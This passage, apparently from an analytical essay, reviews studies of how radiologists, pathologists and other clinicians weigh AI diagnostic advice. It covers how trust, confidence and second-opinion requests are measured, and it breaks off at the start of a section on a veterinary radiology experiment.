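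These two mistakes can offset each other. The radiologist who starts at 30% and sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 6 ends at 43% if she gives the flag a weight of 0.26 and her starting estimate a weight of 0.88. If the flag were independent of her own reading, she should have gone to 72%, so she has badly underused it. If the overlap cuts the ratio to 2, she should have gone to 46%. In that case, she counts the shared evidence twice but discounts the AI so heavily that she ends up only three points too low.

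The mistakes don't cancel when the overlap changes whether the AI's score is evidence for or against disease. Suppose a radiologist sees a dense patch and puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%. The AI gives 50%, and 30% of patients have pneumonia. Taken alone, the AI's score is evidence for pneumonia because it is above the base rate. But the AI may usually score much higher than 50% when a patch that dense is pneumonia. If a 50% score on such films is twice as common without pneumonia as with it, she should lower her estimate to 54%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise it to 72%.

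Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap sends the reader in the wrong direction. In these readings, seeing the AI's advice moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the reference standard. In another 25.1%, the overlap caused no problem, and the advice moved them about 10 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, where they moved in the right direction but risked going too far, they ended about 3 points further away. The average effect across all readings was close to zero.

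From weight of advice alone, we would probably conclude that these radiologists trusted the AI too little and should move further towards it. Moving further would help where their only mistake was to underuse the AI, but make things worse where they were already moving the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, for most patients, it would be better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone.

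The low weight on the AI may not reflect low trust. A radiologist who believed the AI was poor would reasonably discount it, and her *b* would look the same as that of a radiologist who admired the AI but was bad at combining probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right. The survey makes widespread distrust less plausible, though someone who rates AI favourably in a questionnaire may still not use its score. Agarwal and colleagues did rule out the possibility that radiologists worried about liability raise their estimates when the AI's is higher but never lower them. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates on average and did better as a result.

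The result also has limits. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister their method of choosing between models. The weights describe the typical radiologist, and individuals varied enough that 48% of them did improve with the AI. To take logarithms, the researchers had to treat every estimate below 5% as 5% and every one above 95% as 95%, because no evidence could move a reader who was at exactly 0%.

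### Asking about trust as well

Weight of advice and *b* can both be calculated without asking readers whether they trust the AI. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) did ask them, in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, and also recorded how likely each reader thought malignancy was and how confident she was in that estimate. Twenty radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals each assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. They counted the nodules, estimated the probability of malignancy as a percentage and recommended a follow-up, then saw the AI's output and could revise all three answers. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, both before and after seeing the output.

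A separate questionnaire measured trust in the AI with 12 statements, such as "This model is trustworthy". The radiologists filled it in before and after a tutorial about the AI, and again after the seven scans.

| Judgement (140 assessments of each) | Answer changed | Confidence changed | Confidence rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | 82 | 75 |
| Probability of malignancy | 32 | 50 | 42 |
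| Follow-up advice | 12 | 28 | 22 |

The radiologists' confidence changed more often than their answers, and when it changed, it nearly always rose. But their trust in the AI did not change significantly across the whole group. Half of them also saw an explanation of the AI's output that described each nodule, including its size, outline and density. That group's trust fell significantly between the tutorial and the end of the study. A researcher who had recorded only confidence might have concluded that using the AI had increased trust in it.

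Ewals and colleagues suggest that the AI made radiologists more confident, whether or not they agreed with its output, because it gave them an extra check against overlooked nodules. This seems plausible, and it would explain how confidence can rise without trust, since radiologists can feel safer with a second check even if they don't think highly of the AI.

A more specific explanation for the fall in trust is that some radiologists noticed the AI giving different malignancy predictions for nodules with the same description. They would have had less chance to notice this without the descriptions. Participants believed that the AI had written the descriptions, but two expert radiologists had written them, so part of the inconsistency may have come from pairing human descriptions with machine predictions. Each group also had only ten radiologists.

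The probability shifts are hard to interpret as weight of advice. The radiologists estimated the chance of malignancy for the whole patient, while the AI classified each nodule. Several radiologists also found the AI's expression of certainty hard to understand. A "high confidence" prediction of malignancy came with a figure of 0.38, which meant that 38% of such predictions were correct. A radiologist who had already estimated a 60% chance of malignancy could reasonably respond by raising the estimate, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. Of the 32 changes, 24 were increases. All seven patients had cancer, so raising the estimate was always right, and the experiment can't show whether radiologists would have resisted a false alarm.

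Ewals and colleagues also warn against taking an unchanged answer as a lack of trust. The AI may have agreed with the radiologist, or it may have found an extra nodule that didn't matter because she had already seen a more suspicious one.

If clinicians rate their trust after every image rather than at the end, researchers can check whether trust and confidence respond to the same things. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. The explanation named the features the AI had detected and outlined them on the image. The clinicians separately rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the AI's decision.

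Adding the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. Accuracy had risen from 66.2% to 72.3% when the clinicians first received the AI's diagnoses, but it only reached 73.2% with the explanations, a further increase that could easily be chance. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often once they had explanations. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses went from 63% to 67.9%, though there were too few such cases to be sure the increase was real.

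Confidence and trust rose together here, but they did not respond to everything in the same way. Along with the explanations, the clinicians saw how certain the AI was. Their average confidence was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it wasn't, while their trust was 6.95 and 6.96. If trust reflected how much the AI deserved to be believed on each image, it should have been lower when the AI was uncertain. However, the difference in confidence is only 0.13 points, and a gap of 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance, existed before the clinicians could see the AI's certainty. Most of the difference may therefore not be a response to the display.

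Agreement mattered far more to trust. Clinicians gave the AI's decision an average trust score of 7.55 when it matched their own diagnosis and 4.8 when it didn't. This makes trust ratings harder to interpret, because a clinician who is sure that a mole is harmless will distrust a diagnosis of melanoma. Her rating then reflects her confidence in her own diagnosis at least as much as her attitude to the AI. Inferring trust from confidence also gets the order wrong, because she is confident first and then trusts the AI if it agrees with her.

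The explanations raised trust in the melanoma experiment and lowered it in the Dutch one. The AI itself produced the melanoma explanations, and Chanda and colleagues had trained it to use features that dermatologists recognise. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if they had also picked out the same features, although the correlation was very weak (0.087). An explanation can show a reader that the AI reasons as she does or that it contradicts itself, and there is no reason to expect both to affect trust in the same way.

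### More confidence in the same diagnosis

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, counted how often confidence changed while the diagnosis stayed the same. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging each read mammograms of 223 breasts, 2,230 readings in all. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating, both from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again with the AI's output and their own earlier answers, and could revise the category or the confidence rating.

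The BI-RADS category changed in 9.7% of readings, and confidence changed in 19.2%. In 325 readings (14.6%), only confidence changed. Of the 429 changes in confidence, 372 were increases. Residents rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 70.0% of readings before the AI's advice and in 81.3% after it.

Their categories improved much less. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents did catch more of the breasts that the experts had put in category 4 or 5, which usually leads to a biopsy (82.3%, up from 72.0%). But most of their judgments stayed the same, although they had become noticeably more confident in them. Of the 216 categories that changed, 131 moved towards the experts' answer and 80 moved away from it.

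The study had no group that read the mammograms a second time without the AI. Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking again, from four more weeks of training, or from readers seeing their earlier answers and still agreeing with them. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can't be attributed to the AI alone. The same doubt applies to the Dutch radiologists, who also looked at each scan twice.

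The evidence that the AI influenced the categories is stronger. Residents made 67 downgrades and 12 upgrades when the AI reported no findings, and 3 downgrades and 63 upgrades when it reported high suspicion. They could have reached some of the same conclusions as the AI just by rereading, but the split is so lopsided that the AI probably contributed substantially.

Cîrlig and colleagues also asked residents for the reason behind every change. For 83.4% of the changes in confidence alone, residents chose "trust in AI over initial judgment". This is less direct evidence that confidence reflects trust than it appears, because the only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, or "other/unclear". No option described a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed with her, since she had kept her initial judgment and could hardly have trusted the AI over it. Many residents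 may have chosen the trust option because it was the only one that mentioned the AI without mentioning a missed finding.

The reasons for changing the category were more evenly spread. An overlooked finding accounted for 36.6%, trust in the AI for 32.4%, and other or unclear reasons for the rest. When the AI prompts a resident to look again and she sees a mass she had missed, she can judge the mass for herself. She may then change her category by two grades without trusting the AI's assessment at all. The size of the change therefore need not match how much the reader trusts the AI.

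### When the AI is wrong

In all these experiments, the AI was right often enough that moving towards its answer was often sensible. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made the AI less accurate as the experiment went on. They told 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. The participants then judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten.

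Half of the participants used a one-step workflow and half used a two-step workflow. All participants rated their confidence after each recording and their trust in the AI after every fifth recording.

As the AI went from being nearly always right in the first block to always wrong in the last, the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Their average confidence fell by about a tenth, from 3.39 to 3.04, as did their average trust, from 3.40 to 3.03. Only 12.5% of the participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed.

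On a question with two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Anyone who knew about the malfunction could have scored 100% in the last block by choosing the opposite of each recommendation. The AI was least informative in the third block, when it was right half the time. A participant who trusted it less but hadn't worked out what had gone wrong would ideally have ignored it in both the third and last blocks and relied on what she heard herself.

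The two-step group recorded an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly from block to block, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who repeatedly disagreed with a supposedly excellent AI began to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's. Recording an answer first did not prevent them from giving it up. In the last block, only 52% of their final answers were correct, which was below both their unaided accuracy and the one-step group's 65%.

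This explanation is tentative because every participant heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could also have lowered their confidence. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which could also have lowered confidence, although unaided confidence had already fallen by the third block. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that confidence fell faster than trust, but they base this on which blocks differed significantly from the first, and participants rated their trust far less often than their confidence.

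If their explanation is right, a fall in readers' confidence in their own judgments can be a sign that they trust the AI too much. It would then be wrong to conclude that these participants had lost trust in the AI, which is how such a fall is usually interpreted.

Residents reading mammograms also changed their minds more often when they were initially less confident, though Cîrlig and colleagues counted all changes, whether or not the AI was right. The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 23.3% of readings with an initial confidence of 1 and in 3.6% of those with an initial confidence of 5. Readers who were most confident before they saw the AI's advice used it least, so their high confidence ratings are poor evidence that they trusted it.

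## Requests for a second opinion as a measure of confidence

The radiologist uses the slider to state a belief about the patient, but requesting a second opinion is a decision in which her confidence is only one factor. Friedman and colleagues nevertheless treated reluctance to seek help as confidence itself, and Fogliato and colleagues used the second-opinion rate as a proxy for confidence.

### The request as a decision

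Asking a colleague pays off only if the reader's call is wrong and the colleague catches the error, and it pays off more when the error would have been costly. She should therefore ask when

(chance of being wrong) × (share of errors a colleague would catch) × (cost of an error) > cost of asking

The harm from an error and the burden of asking can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of her call, a colleague would catch half of her errors, and the burden of asking is 4. If the harm from an error would be 100, the expected benefit of asking is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so she asks. If the harm would be 50, the benefit is 2.5 and she doesn't ask, even though she is still 90% sure.

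Asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the other two terms. If an error costs 100, this threshold is 8%, so the reader asks whenever her confidence is below 92%. If an error costs 50, the threshold is 16%, and she asks whenever her confidence is below 84%. A researcher who sees a tick therefore learns only that the reader's confidence was below some threshold, which depends on the other terms in the formula. In the table, the reader is 90% sure throughout.

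| Situation | Errors caught | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Expected benefit | Does she ask? | Asks if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious finding | 50% | 100 | 4 | 5 | Yes | 92% |
| Less serious finding | 50% | 50 | 4 | 2.5 | No | 84% |
| Serious finding, less skilled colleague | 20% | 100 | 4 | 2 | No | 80% |
| Serious finding, busy shift | 50% | 100 | 8 | 5 | No | 84% |
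| Less serious finding, colleague at the next desk | 50% | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes | 96% |

Seniority can make a reader either more or less likely to request a second opinion. A trainee has plenty of colleagues who know more than she does, but worry about looking incompetent may make her less willing to ask them. A department's leading expert doesn't have that worry, but may have nobody better to ask.

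Legal exposure also complicates the use of second-opinion requests as a measure of confidence. A colleague who agrees with the reader may protect her in court even if he catches no errors, so she has a reason to ask about diagnoses she is sure of. But if he disagrees and she turns out to be wrong, his opinion may become evidence against her.

The formula also omits the chance that the colleague talks her out of a correct answer. Suppose he would do that for 2% of her correct calls, and that such an error also causes a harm of 100. The expected harm is 0.90 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8, which cuts the benefit of asking about the serious finding from 5 to 3.2. That is less than the burden of asking, so she should not ask.

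### Two ways AI can lower the rate

AI can lower the second-opinion rate by making the reader more confident. If its output raises her confidence in the serious finding from 90% to 95%, the expected benefit of a second opinion falls from 5 to 2.5, and she stops requesting one.

The AI can also lower the rate of requests by making a colleague's opinion less useful. Suppose the reader is still 90% sure after seeing the AI's output, but the errors she might be making are now mostly ones that neither the AI nor a colleague would catch. If the share of those errors that a colleague would catch falls from 50% to 30%, the benefit of asking is 3, and she again stops asking. She is no surer than before, but she expects less from a second opinion.

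A researcher who counts only requests would see the same fall in both cases and might report both as a rise in confidence. Recording the reader's confidence as well would distinguish the two cases, although the calculation is more complicated if the AI changes her judgments. Since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, a reader who is 90% sure either way might want a second opinion only when she has judged a shadow harmless. If the AI leads her to judge more shadows suspicious, she may then make fewer requests even though neither her confidence nor what a colleague could add has changed.

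AI can raise the rate too, most obviously by contradicting her and making her doubt a call she had been happy with.

### What 187 pathologists wanted

The best evidence on which readers request second opinions, and for which cases, comes from pathologists diagnosing moles and melanomas without AI, rather than from readers of X-rays. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used readings by 187 US pathologists, each of whom had examined 48 skin biopsies from a collection of 240. For every biopsy, the pathologists said whether they would ask for a second pathologist's opinion before finalising the report, assuming one was available. They could answer that laboratory policy required it, that they wanted it because the diagnosis was difficult or uncertain, or both.

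Offering those two reasons separately was a good idea, because with a single tick box, a pathologist who was sure of a deep melanoma but had to follow policy would have seemed unsure. The pathologists wanted a second opinion for diagnostic reasons in 43.4% of the 8,976 readings. They wanted one most often when they had diagnosed a severely dysplastic mole, which looks very abnormal but falls short of melanoma, and least often when they had diagnosed something benign. By contrast, policy required a second opinion more often for more severe diagnoses. Pathologists reported that it did so for 10.5% of their benign diagnoses, 40.1% of melanomas in situ (confined to the top layer of the skin) and 47.8% of the thicker invasive melanomas. For the thicker melanomas, policy required second opinions more often than pathologists wanted them.

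In breast pathology, whether a pathologist seeks a second opinion varies widely by individual and by institutional policy, according to NEJM. Comparing second-opinion rates at a hospital with AI and one without would therefore be a poor way to measure AI's effect on confidence.

Piepkorn and colleagues also simulated the effect of second opinions. They sorted diagnoses into five classes of severity, then combined one pathologist's diagnosis with a second pathologist's independent diagnosis, adding a third if the first two disagreed. The final diagnosis was the majority's, or the one of middle severity if all three differed. They compared the results with the consensus of three experts.

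| When the first pathologist gets a second opinion | Diagnoses in the wrong class |
|---|---|
| Never | 47.9% |
| Only when the first diagnosis is melanoma in situ or worse | 48.5% |
| Only when the pathologist wants one | 45.5% |
| When the pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 45.3% |
| Always | 44.8% |

The pathologists' wishes were a decent guide to where a second opinion would help. Getting one whenever they wanted it covered 43.4% of readings and brought an improvement of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points from getting one for every reading. Choosing the same number of readings at random would have brought only about 1.3 points, and the rule based on severity brought no improvement. All these differences are small, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the pathologists evidently had some sense of which of their diagnoses were unreliable.

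Even with a second opinion every time, the pathologists' error rate fell by only about 6%, whereas the imaginary radiologist's colleague would catch half of the errors. The reduction was small because the pathologists mostly erred by putting lesions in too mild a class, and second opinions didn't lower that rate, which was 41.6% without them and 41.7% with them. A colleague who also tends to underrate lesions can't correct this error. The pathologists seldom put a lesion in too severe a class, and second opinions halved that rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The biopsies were also deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the share of errors caught would probably be different in routine work.

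The choice of colleague mattered much more. General pathologists misclassified 52.8% of lesions on their own, 50.1% with further opinions from other general pathologists, and 40.7% with further opinions from specialists in skin pathology, relative reductions of about 5% and 23%. A general pathologist with access to a specialist therefore has over four times as much reason to ask for a second opinion as an equally confident one who can ask only other generalists.

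In the simulation, the second pathologist never knew what the first had decided, whereas a real consultant usually does. Healio (2022) reports on an experiment in which dermatopathologists were 1.38 times as likely to give a milder diagnosis when they knew that an earlier diagnosis was milder, and 1.52 times as likely to give a more severe one when the earlier one was more severe. Some abandoned a correct diagnosis. Before the experiment, 85% had said they preferred to see the first diagnosis, and none thought it greatly influenced them. Joann Elmore, who worked on this experiment and on the one with 187 pathologists, told UCLA Health that doctors giving a second opinion should not see the first if the aim is an independent view. A reader who knows that her colleague tends to follow her diagnosis has less reason to consult him, even when she is unsure.

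The pathologists also had motives other than accuracy. Piepkorn and colleagues cite a survey of 207 pathologists, in which 78% thought second opinions made diagnoses more accurate and 62% thought they protected the pathologist from malpractice suits.

### Do requests follow confidence?

The same 187 pathologists also rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 6. In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023) combined these ratings with the requests, and did the same for 115 pathologists who had read breast biopsies. They calculated the area under a ROC curve for each pathologist to measure how well the confidence ratings separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. The average was 0.64 for skin and 0.66 for breast, modestly better than guessing. Individual results ranged from 0.37 to 0.87 for skin, and neither experience nor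 specialist training predicted who would do well.

Pathologists whose confidence better predicted their accuracy also directed their requests for second opinions more toward their incorrect diagnoses. For a skin pathologist with an area of 0.8, the odds of wanting a second opinion were 4.59 times as high for an incorrect diagnosis as for a correct one. With an area of 0.5, the odds were only 1.18 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. If both pathologists wanted a second opinion on 30% of their correct diagnoses, the first would want one on 66% of the incorrect ones and the second on 34%.

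We would expect this if doubt drives requests, but the evidence is indirect because Clayton and colleagues compared requests with accuracy rather than with the confidence rating for the same biopsy. The breast results also suggest that something besides confidence influenced requests. Even with an area of 0.5, a breast pathologist's odds of asking were 1.57 times as high for incorrect diagnoses as for correct ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. These pathologists' requests picked out some errors that their confidence ratings had missed. Perhaps they habitually asked about diagnoses they knew cause a lot of disagreement, even when they felt sure.

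Confidence ratings can instead track accuracy more clearly than requests do. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 117 internal medicine residents eight written cases to diagnose. Their confidence was about 12 points higher (out of 100) when they were right than when they were wrong. They wanted additional resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The question covered resources of any kind, and residents answered it only after they had diagnosed all the cases, so it was a less precise measure than the pathologists' question.

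A better-known experiment suggests that doctors may not ask for help even when they badly need it. In 2013, Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists received the details of each case in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test result, and at each stage they gave their diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they also listed any help they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion, informal advice from a colleague, a referral or something to read.

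The internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If their requests for help had followed their confidence perfectly, they would have asked for hardly any more help with the harder cases, which nearly everyone got wrong, and their requests would have been a very poor measure of how much help they needed.

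More confident internists requested fewer diagnostic tests, but it is less clear whether they were also less likely to want a second opinion. CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast episode that includes interviews with Meyer and Singh, states that the more confident doctors were less likely to "order a test or seek a consult". Singh adds that doctors did not seek help when they most needed it. However, the main result that Meyer and colleagues reported for confidence was about tests. They also found that internists wanted more reference materials for harder cases, but reported no comparable result for second opinions. A doctor can order a scan without admitting to anyone that she is stuck, so the link between confidence and tests is weak evidence that more confident doctors consult colleagues less.

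The link between confidence and action may also depend on experience. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 skin images to medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. For each image, participants chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence, and then chose to do nothing, order tests, consult a specialist or start treatment. The correlation between a participant's confidence and the choice to act rather than do nothing averaged 0.53 for certified dermatologists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. The same rise in confidence might therefore change what a certified dermatologist does but not what a student does. The correlations can't show how closely consultation alone follows confidence, because a confident dermatologist who treated and a doubtful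 one who consulted were both counted as acting.

### Confidence in the adviser

A reader can only guess what share of errors a colleague would catch. She may ask for a second opinion because she doubts herself, because she thinks highly of the colleague, or both. To separate these reasons, researchers have to measure both, as Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) did in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*.

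In one study, 200 US adults planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Before each one, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it themselves, and their confidence in the information a text-generating AI would give them and in working with one. They could then click a button for the AI's advice, which was the same for everyone. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

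Participants requested advice for 81% of the events. They were more likely to request it when they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely when they had more confidence in themselves. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between ratings) in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about 5, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. Of the 200 participants, 126 always requested advice and 16 never did, so part of this pattern comes from differences between people rather than from the same person asking about some events and not others.

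Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same two influences, confidence in oneself and confidence in the adviser, on requests for advice from other people. It is reasonable to expect both to affect a radiologist deciding whether to consult a colleague, although planning a dinner party is a very different task from reading an X-ray. If she stops asking, she may have become more confident in herself or less confident in her colleague, and her requests alone won't show which. A researcher could find out by asking her, before she decides, how confident she is in her own reading and in her colleague's.

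A radiologist's decision not to consult a colleague is much weaker evidence of trust in an AI than a decision to consult the AI itself. Choosing to consult an AI reflects confidence in it, but not consulting a colleague reflects the radiologist's confidence in herself and in the colleague, and may have nothing to do with the AI.

In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues gave the AI's advice for two of the four events to a random subset of 300 new participants. They conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves, which would be the first of the two ways AI can lower requests. The evidence for this is weak. Among people who began with average confidence, ratings after the task were the same with and without advice. The effect appeared only as a weaker link between confidence before and after the task among those who received advice. These people were also no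 more confident when they later planned an event without it.

### Saying one would ask, and asking

Nearly all the medical requests in this section were hypothetical. The pathologists could not get a second opinion, and the researchers told them to assume that a colleague was available, which removed one of the main obstacles to asking. In the event-planning experiment, people did get advice, but it took only a click and a two-second wait.

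If asking for a second opinion had no drawbacks, a pathologist with any doubt should ask, as long as the colleague's advice did more good than harm. The pathologists wanted a second opinion in fewer than half of their readings, so they must have imagined some drawback to asking or answered from habit. Each may have imagined a different drawback, and the researchers have no way of knowing what it was.

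When a reader asks for a second opinion on a real shift, a colleague has to interrupt their own work and the patient waits longer for a report. In a study, the reader only ticks a box, which suggests that readers request second opinions more often in studies than they would on a real shift. But a mistake in a study doesn't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, so readers may care less about being wrong and request second opinions less often. It is impossible to say in general whether a study reduces the burden of asking or the consequences of an error more.

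Any exaggeration may not cancel out even when the same readers work with and without AI. Suppose again that a colleague catches half of the reader's errors, an error counts as a loss of 100, and the AI raises her confidence from 90% to 95%.

| Cost of asking | Asks if confidence is below | Without AI (90% sure) | With AI (95% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Asks | Asks |
| 4 | 92% | Asks | Doesn't ask |
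| 10 | 80% | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

With AI, the reader's confidence rises by 5 points whatever the burden of requesting a second opinion, but her requests depend on that burden. If she imagines a burden of 1 in the study but faces a burden of 4 at work, the study will show no effect of AI on her requests, even though AI would change them in the clinic. If she imagines a burden of 4 but faces a burden of 10, the study will show a fall in requests that she wouldn't make at work even without AI.

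Researchers could deal with much of this by charging for each request and delivering a real second opinion. Agarwal and colleagues already offered some radiologists a bonus for accurate estimates, so money is a practical unit for both costs. Suppose a reader earns $1 for each correct final call, pays 5 cents to consult a colleague, and knows from practice cases that he corrects half of her errors and never leads her to change a correct call. If only money is at stake, she should ask only when she thinks her chance of being wrong is above 10%. Her requests would then show which cases she was less than 90% confident about, and varying the price would show how far below 90% her confidence was.

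## The veterinary radiology experiment that used both measures

Fogliato and colleagues collected a likelihood, a call and a second-opinion request from the same reader for each finding, so the two measures of confidence can be compared directly. However, they did not charge readers for requests or give them a colleague to consult.

### Two groups, one set of X-rays

The readers were veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering the AI for its own use. Of the 24 selected, 19 completed the experiment, 11 in the one-step workflow and 8 in the two-step workflow. The researchers balanced the groups for experience (a median of nine years in each) and for whether readers had labelled images for AI training.

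Everyone read the same 40 X-rays in two sessions of 20. The researchers had favoured X-rays on which the original labellers disagreed. Readers got one image per dog and no clinical history. The AI's score for each finding was the average of eight neural networks' estimates, and readers saw this score as well as the red triangle. One-step readers saw both from the start, while two-step readers clicked a button to reveal them after giving their first answers.

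Measured against the labellers' majority, the AI was right on 94% of findings, one-step readers on 91% and two-step readers on 90%. Marking every finding absent would have scored 93%, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Only 52% of the findings the AI flagged were present according to the majority, so readers had good reason to question a flag.

### How the AI changed the calls

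One-step readers agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and two-step readers on 89%. Most of that agreement was on findings that both the reader and the AI considered absent, so the findings the AI flagged are more informative. One-step readers called 71% of those present, compared with 65% for two-step readers. If the order made no difference, a gap at least that large in the predicted direction would occur about 7% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues had set a lenient limit of 10%, so they counted the difference as significant.

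Stronger evidence comes from findings with scores close to 60%. A score of 61% is hardly better evidence than a score of 59%, and readers could see the score, so the triangle gave them no further information about the dog. Readers who went only by the evidence would call findings present at nearly the same rate just above and just below 60%. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a straight line to the share of findings called present at each score, and allowed it to jump at 60%. The jump was 24 percentage points for one-step readers and 11 for two-step readers, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

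Some of the two-step group's 11 points probably come from the straight line fitting badly around 60%, because those readers made their first calls before seeing any triangle and rarely changed them. They revised 70 of 10,560 calls. In 47 of these, the AI had flagged a finding that the reader had not called present, and in 18 the reader had called a finding present that the AI had not flagged. Readers switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of their disagreements with it.

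The published percentages imply that two-step readers called about 61% of flagged findings present before they saw the flags, 4 points fewer than afterwards. If the groups were otherwise alike, seeing the AI from the start had more than twice the effect of seeing it late (10 points instead of 4). One-step readers called 71% of flagged findings present, although only 52% of the flags were correct. The flags don't explain all of that gap, because two-step readers had called 61% of the same findings present before seeing them, which means these radiologists were readier to call a finding present than the labellers' majority was.

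Fogliato and colleagues examined what happened when the AI was wrong using the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the majority label is most reliable there. One-step readers agreed with the AI on 96% of the findings it got right and 38% of those it got wrong, compared with 94% and 34% for two-step readers. Seeing the AI's output early seems to have increased agreement with both good and bad advice, although the 4-point gap for bad advice is no larger than its margin of error. However, one-step readers missed 11% of the findings the AI correctly flagged, compared with 8% for two-step readers, which doesn't fit this pattern because seeing the flags early should have made such misses rarer.

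The order mattered less for critical findings. The lead radiologist had marked some of the 33 findings as critical, meaning that the animal would need immediate care. Of the flagged critical findings, one-step readers called 67% present and two-step readers 65%. For the other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

### Second-opinion rates

Readers in both groups wanted a second opinion on about 1% of findings. With 33 findings per X-ray, that comes to about one request for every three X-rays, or 13 per reader over the experiment. This rate can't be compared with the pathologists' much higher one, because they gave one answer per biopsy.

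The groups differed in when they asked for second opinions. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard error, roughly how much the rate would typically vary with a different sample of readers. The last column is calculated from the published rates and standard errors.

| Reader's call and AI flag | One-step | Two-step | Difference in points (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called present, not flagged | 11% ± 4 | 6% ± 3 | +5 (−5 to +15) |
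| The same, critical findings only | 22% ± 7 | 9% ± 6 | +13 (−5 to +31) |
| Not called present, flagged | 2% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 | +1 (−2 to +4) |
| Called present, flagged | 1% ± 1 | 3% ± 1 | −2 (−5 to +1) |

Every interval includes zero. Fogliato and colleagues report significance tests for agreement with the AI and for the questionnaire, but not for these rates. Their abstract still states without qualification that two-step readers who disagreed with the AI were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

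The published figures allow a rough test. The groups consist of different people, so the standard error of the first difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, the same as the difference itself. If the order had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about a third of the time. For critical findings, the standard error is 9.2 points, and a gap of at least 13 points would appear about one time in six. Neither result meets the researchers' own 10% limit. The 2-point gap in the last row is harder to judge because rounding to whole percentages greatly affects numbers that small.

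Another weakness of the result for critical findings is that Fogliato and colleagues decided to separate out these findings only after seeing some of their results. They had planned the comparison of flagged with unflagged findings beforehand.

The standard errors are large because the answers come from so few people. The one-step group's 11% covers roughly 900 findings, about 80 per reader. If those 900 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1 point, but it is 4 points, which is what about 60 independent answers would give. Some readers never asked for a second opinion, and more experienced readers asked less often. A rate of 11% could mean that all eleven readers requested second opinions on 11% of these findings, or that three requested them on 40% and eight never did. A single reader who requested them on half of her findings would add 4.5 points to the group's rate,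 almost the whole gap.

The overall pattern is better supported than any one row. When one-step readers called a finding present, they wanted a second opinion 10 percentage points more often if the AI had not flagged it. For two-step readers, the flag made a difference of only 3 points. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance 5% to 18% of the time, depending on how closely each reader's rate for flagged findings matches her rate for unflagged ones. That is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more readers, but not enough to conclude that the order changes who asks for a second opinion.

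### The likelihoods show no such difference

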